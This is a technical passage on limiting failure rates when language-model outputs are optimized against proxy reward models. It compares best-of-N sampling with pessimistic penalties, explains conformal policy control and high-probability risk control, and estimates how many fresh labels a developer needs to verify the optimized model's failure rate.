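Pessimism prevented the losses with OASST but reduced the gains with ARMO-RM, most clearly for Mistral-7B. On harder mathematics and multiple-choice questions, most differences were within the margin of error. The comparison also gave pessimism an advantage, because Huang and colleagues used the best β for each case but kept N fixed for best-of-N. When they tuned N as well, the two methods performed similarly.

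Hsu and colleagues found the same trade-off on mathematics, multiple-choice and chatbot questions. Best-of-N often got worse as N grew, while the χ² method avoided the decline but stopped improving early. Their own method moves between a KL and a χ² penalty for each prompt, depending on how many answers score near the top. It reached higher accuracy than the χ² method without declining later. That rule uses only proxy scores, which can't show whether the top-rated answers are good. It worked with the reward models they tested but could still fail with a different one.

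### A cap set by a safe policy's record

No past test says directly what β should be. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, start instead from a failure rate that the developer is willing to accept, and work out how far the optimized policy may move. Their method needs a safe policy, meaning one whose failure rate is already within the tolerance. It works as follows:

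1. Collect outputs from the safe policy, label each as a failure or not, and keep a calibration set out of the optimization.
2. Optimize a new policy by any method.
3. For a trial cap c, cut back every output that the new policy produces more than c times as often as the safe one, then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
4. Estimate the capped policy's failure rate by weighting the calibration cases by their density ratios. Add one imaginary failure with the largest weight that the next output could have.
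5. Start with a low cap, raise it until the estimate exceeds the tolerance, and keep the last cap that passed.

In the earlier test of 3,000 answers, 6 of the 30 long answers and 30 of the others had errors. The optimized chatbot raises the share of long answers from 1% to 30%, which gives an estimated failure rate of 7.6%, including the imaginary failure. If the tolerance is 5%, the search stops at a cap of about 15, where long answers make up 18% of the output.

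Rejection sampling enforces the cap. The system draws an answer from the optimized chatbot and always keeps it if it is short. If the answer is long, the system keeps it about half the time and otherwise draws again. The developer can change the tolerance later without retraining.

The search has to start from the safe end. If the developer estimated the failure rate at every cap and took the highest one that passed, the choice would favour caps with estimates that happened to be too low, which is the optimizer's curse in another form. By stopping at the first failure, the method keeps this effect under control. The guarantee is that the average failure rate is at most

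tolerance + max(tolerance, 1 − tolerance) × instability,

where the instability is the average relative change in the cap when one calibration case is replaced by another. With a tolerance of 5% and an instability of 1%, the limit is just under 6%.

The imaginary failure protects against flaws that the calibration set missed, and a KL limit offers no comparable protection. If none of 3,000 safe answers had failed, a tolerance of 5% would allow a density ratio of up to about 158. A test of that size would usually miss a flaw that occurs in 1 of 10,000 safe answers, but at that ratio the flaw could occur in at most 1.6% of the new output.

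The method makes no assumption about the proxy's accuracy, because it controls a failure that people have labelled directly. It assumes that the safe policy is safe, that prompts keep coming from the same distribution, and that the same output to the same prompt is as likely to fail as before. Each policy must also be able to produce whatever the others can, with probabilities that the developer can compute. The exact weights involve every ordering of the data, so Prinster and colleagues approximate them by treating all past policies as one mixture. The theorem doesn't cover that approximation.

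In one experiment, a model chose which cases to label next from data on robot arms, aircraft wings and health care. Some cases were off limits, and the model tended to choose them because it favored uncertain cases. A method for limiting these violations, set to tolerate 20%, kept them at that target while prediction error fell. On some of the data, the model predicted better with the limit than without it.

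Another experiment used artificial problems that imitate the design of biological sequences. A small language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols, many of which broke the rules for a feasible design. Without control, the infeasible share soon rose above 80%. Tolerances above 60% gave slightly better designs than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer tests. This evidence is useful for searches that can discard failures, but a 60% tolerance would be far too high for a chatbot that gives medical advice.

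### From an average to a high-probability guarantee

The guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets, so the share of flawed answers can exceed the tolerance for a particular set. If 1 in 1,000 safe answers has a flaw, a sample of 3,000 will contain no flawed answers about 5% of the time. The cap could then allow a density ratio of 158, and flawed answers could make up 16% of the output, three times the tolerance, even though the average over calibration sets would still be within the limit.

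Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, aim to make such cases rare. For each policy on a fixed list of candidates, they estimate the failure rate and add a safety margin. To set the margin, they simulate random fluctuations in all the estimates together and choose a level that the largest fluctuation exceeds with probability δ. They deploy a candidate only if its estimate plus the margin is within the tolerance, and otherwise use the safe policy. Because the margin covers all the candidates at once, the developer can pick whichever passing candidate performs best.

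The probability of deploying a policy that exceeds the tolerance is then at most δ, but only in the limit of many observations, and the theorem doesn't give a sufficient number. It also requires every policy to give every action some minimum probability. That is reasonable for a choice between a few treatments but hard to meet for a language model with a huge number of possible answers.

Guo and colleagues tested the method on breast cancer diagnosis with a 4% tolerance for missed cancers, and on choosing investments with a 10% tolerance for picking the worst one. Over 500 runs of each, with δ at 10%, it had the lowest failure rate of the methods they compared and met the high-probability target. It also met the target on safety questions for a language model, with a tolerance of 10% and δ at 20%. But they fixed the sequence of models in advance for that experiment, so it didn't test what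 happens when the answers influence the next model.

### Why an old calibration lapses

A safety margin calibrated on data from one policy can fail for the new policy that uses it. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman et al., 2026) studies this problem in control systems, where the margin determines the controller, the controller determines which states the system visits, and those states determine the model errors the margin must cover.

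In one example, a system must keep its position at or above 0, but the engineers' model has the effect of the control input backwards. The old policy always applied an input that actually moved the system away from 0, so every calibration run was safe. The new controller follows the model and adds a margin for the errors measured in those runs. Near 0, it pushes in the direction the model predicts is safe, and the system crosses the boundary. A larger margin makes the controller push harder in the wrong direction.

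Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues therefore set a limit on how much the model error may grow in one update, and restrict the update to stay within that limit. After each update, they collect new calibration runs under the current policy.

### What one round of new labels buys

Developers of a chatbot can do the same by labelling a random sample of its current output. This gives them the ordinary held-out guarantee for Q. They don't need density ratios or the assumption of covariate shift, because the labels record how the new outputs are judged now. The labels must still be good evidence of the true objective.

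The number of labels needed depends on the claim. The first three rows of the table use Hoeffding's inequality, and the others use the exact probability of seeing so few failures.

| Claim about the failure rate under Q, with 95% confidence | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| Known to within 5 percentage points | 740 |
| Known to within 2.5 percentage points | 2,950 |
| Known to within 1 percentage point | 18,400 |
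| Below 1%, if the test finds no failures | 300 |
| Below 1%, if the test finds two failures | 630 |
| Below 0.1%, if the test finds no failures | 3,000 |

These are minimum numbers, and a proxy that meets the standard can still fail the test. If the true failure rate is 0.5%, a sample of 300 will contain no failures only 22% of the time. To have about an 80% chance of showing that the rate is below 1%, the developers need roughly 1,950 labels and can accept up to 12 failures among them.

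New labels are far more efficient than old ones after strong selection. For a failure limit of 1%, best-of-1,000 needed 300,000 clean cases from P, but it needs only 300 if they come from the answers it returns. Producing those 300 answers requires generating and scoring 300,000 candidates, which a computer can do without a labeller.

The guarantee no longer holds once the optimizer moves, and the relevant density ratio is then between the current output and the last output tested. In the earlier example, where the mean drifts by one standard deviation in each of five rounds, the error in a single test at the start would have to be below 1 in 7 trillion to keep the final bound under 10%. If the developers instead test before each round, each test only has to cover a shift of one standard deviation. They then need about 820 clean cases per round, or 4,100 in all. For all five limits to hold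 together with 95% confidence, they need about 1,250 per round.

The effective sample size gives a rough rule for when to label again. If the last test had 3,000 cases and the developers want the equivalent of at least 300, they can keep optimizing until the coverage, measured from the last tested output, reaches 10. This corresponds to a shift of 1.5 standard deviations in the normal example, or to best-of-19. For language models, they can estimate coverage by averaging the density ratios of sampled answers, though a few hundred answers may miss the rare, very large ratios.

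If a test finds too many failures, developers will want to retrain the reward model on the new labels. They then can't use those labels to test it. A fresh sample from Q would measure the retrained model's error on Q, but optimizing against the new scores will move the language model's output away from Q. The developers therefore need to label another batch of output, sampled after training the language model against the new reward model.
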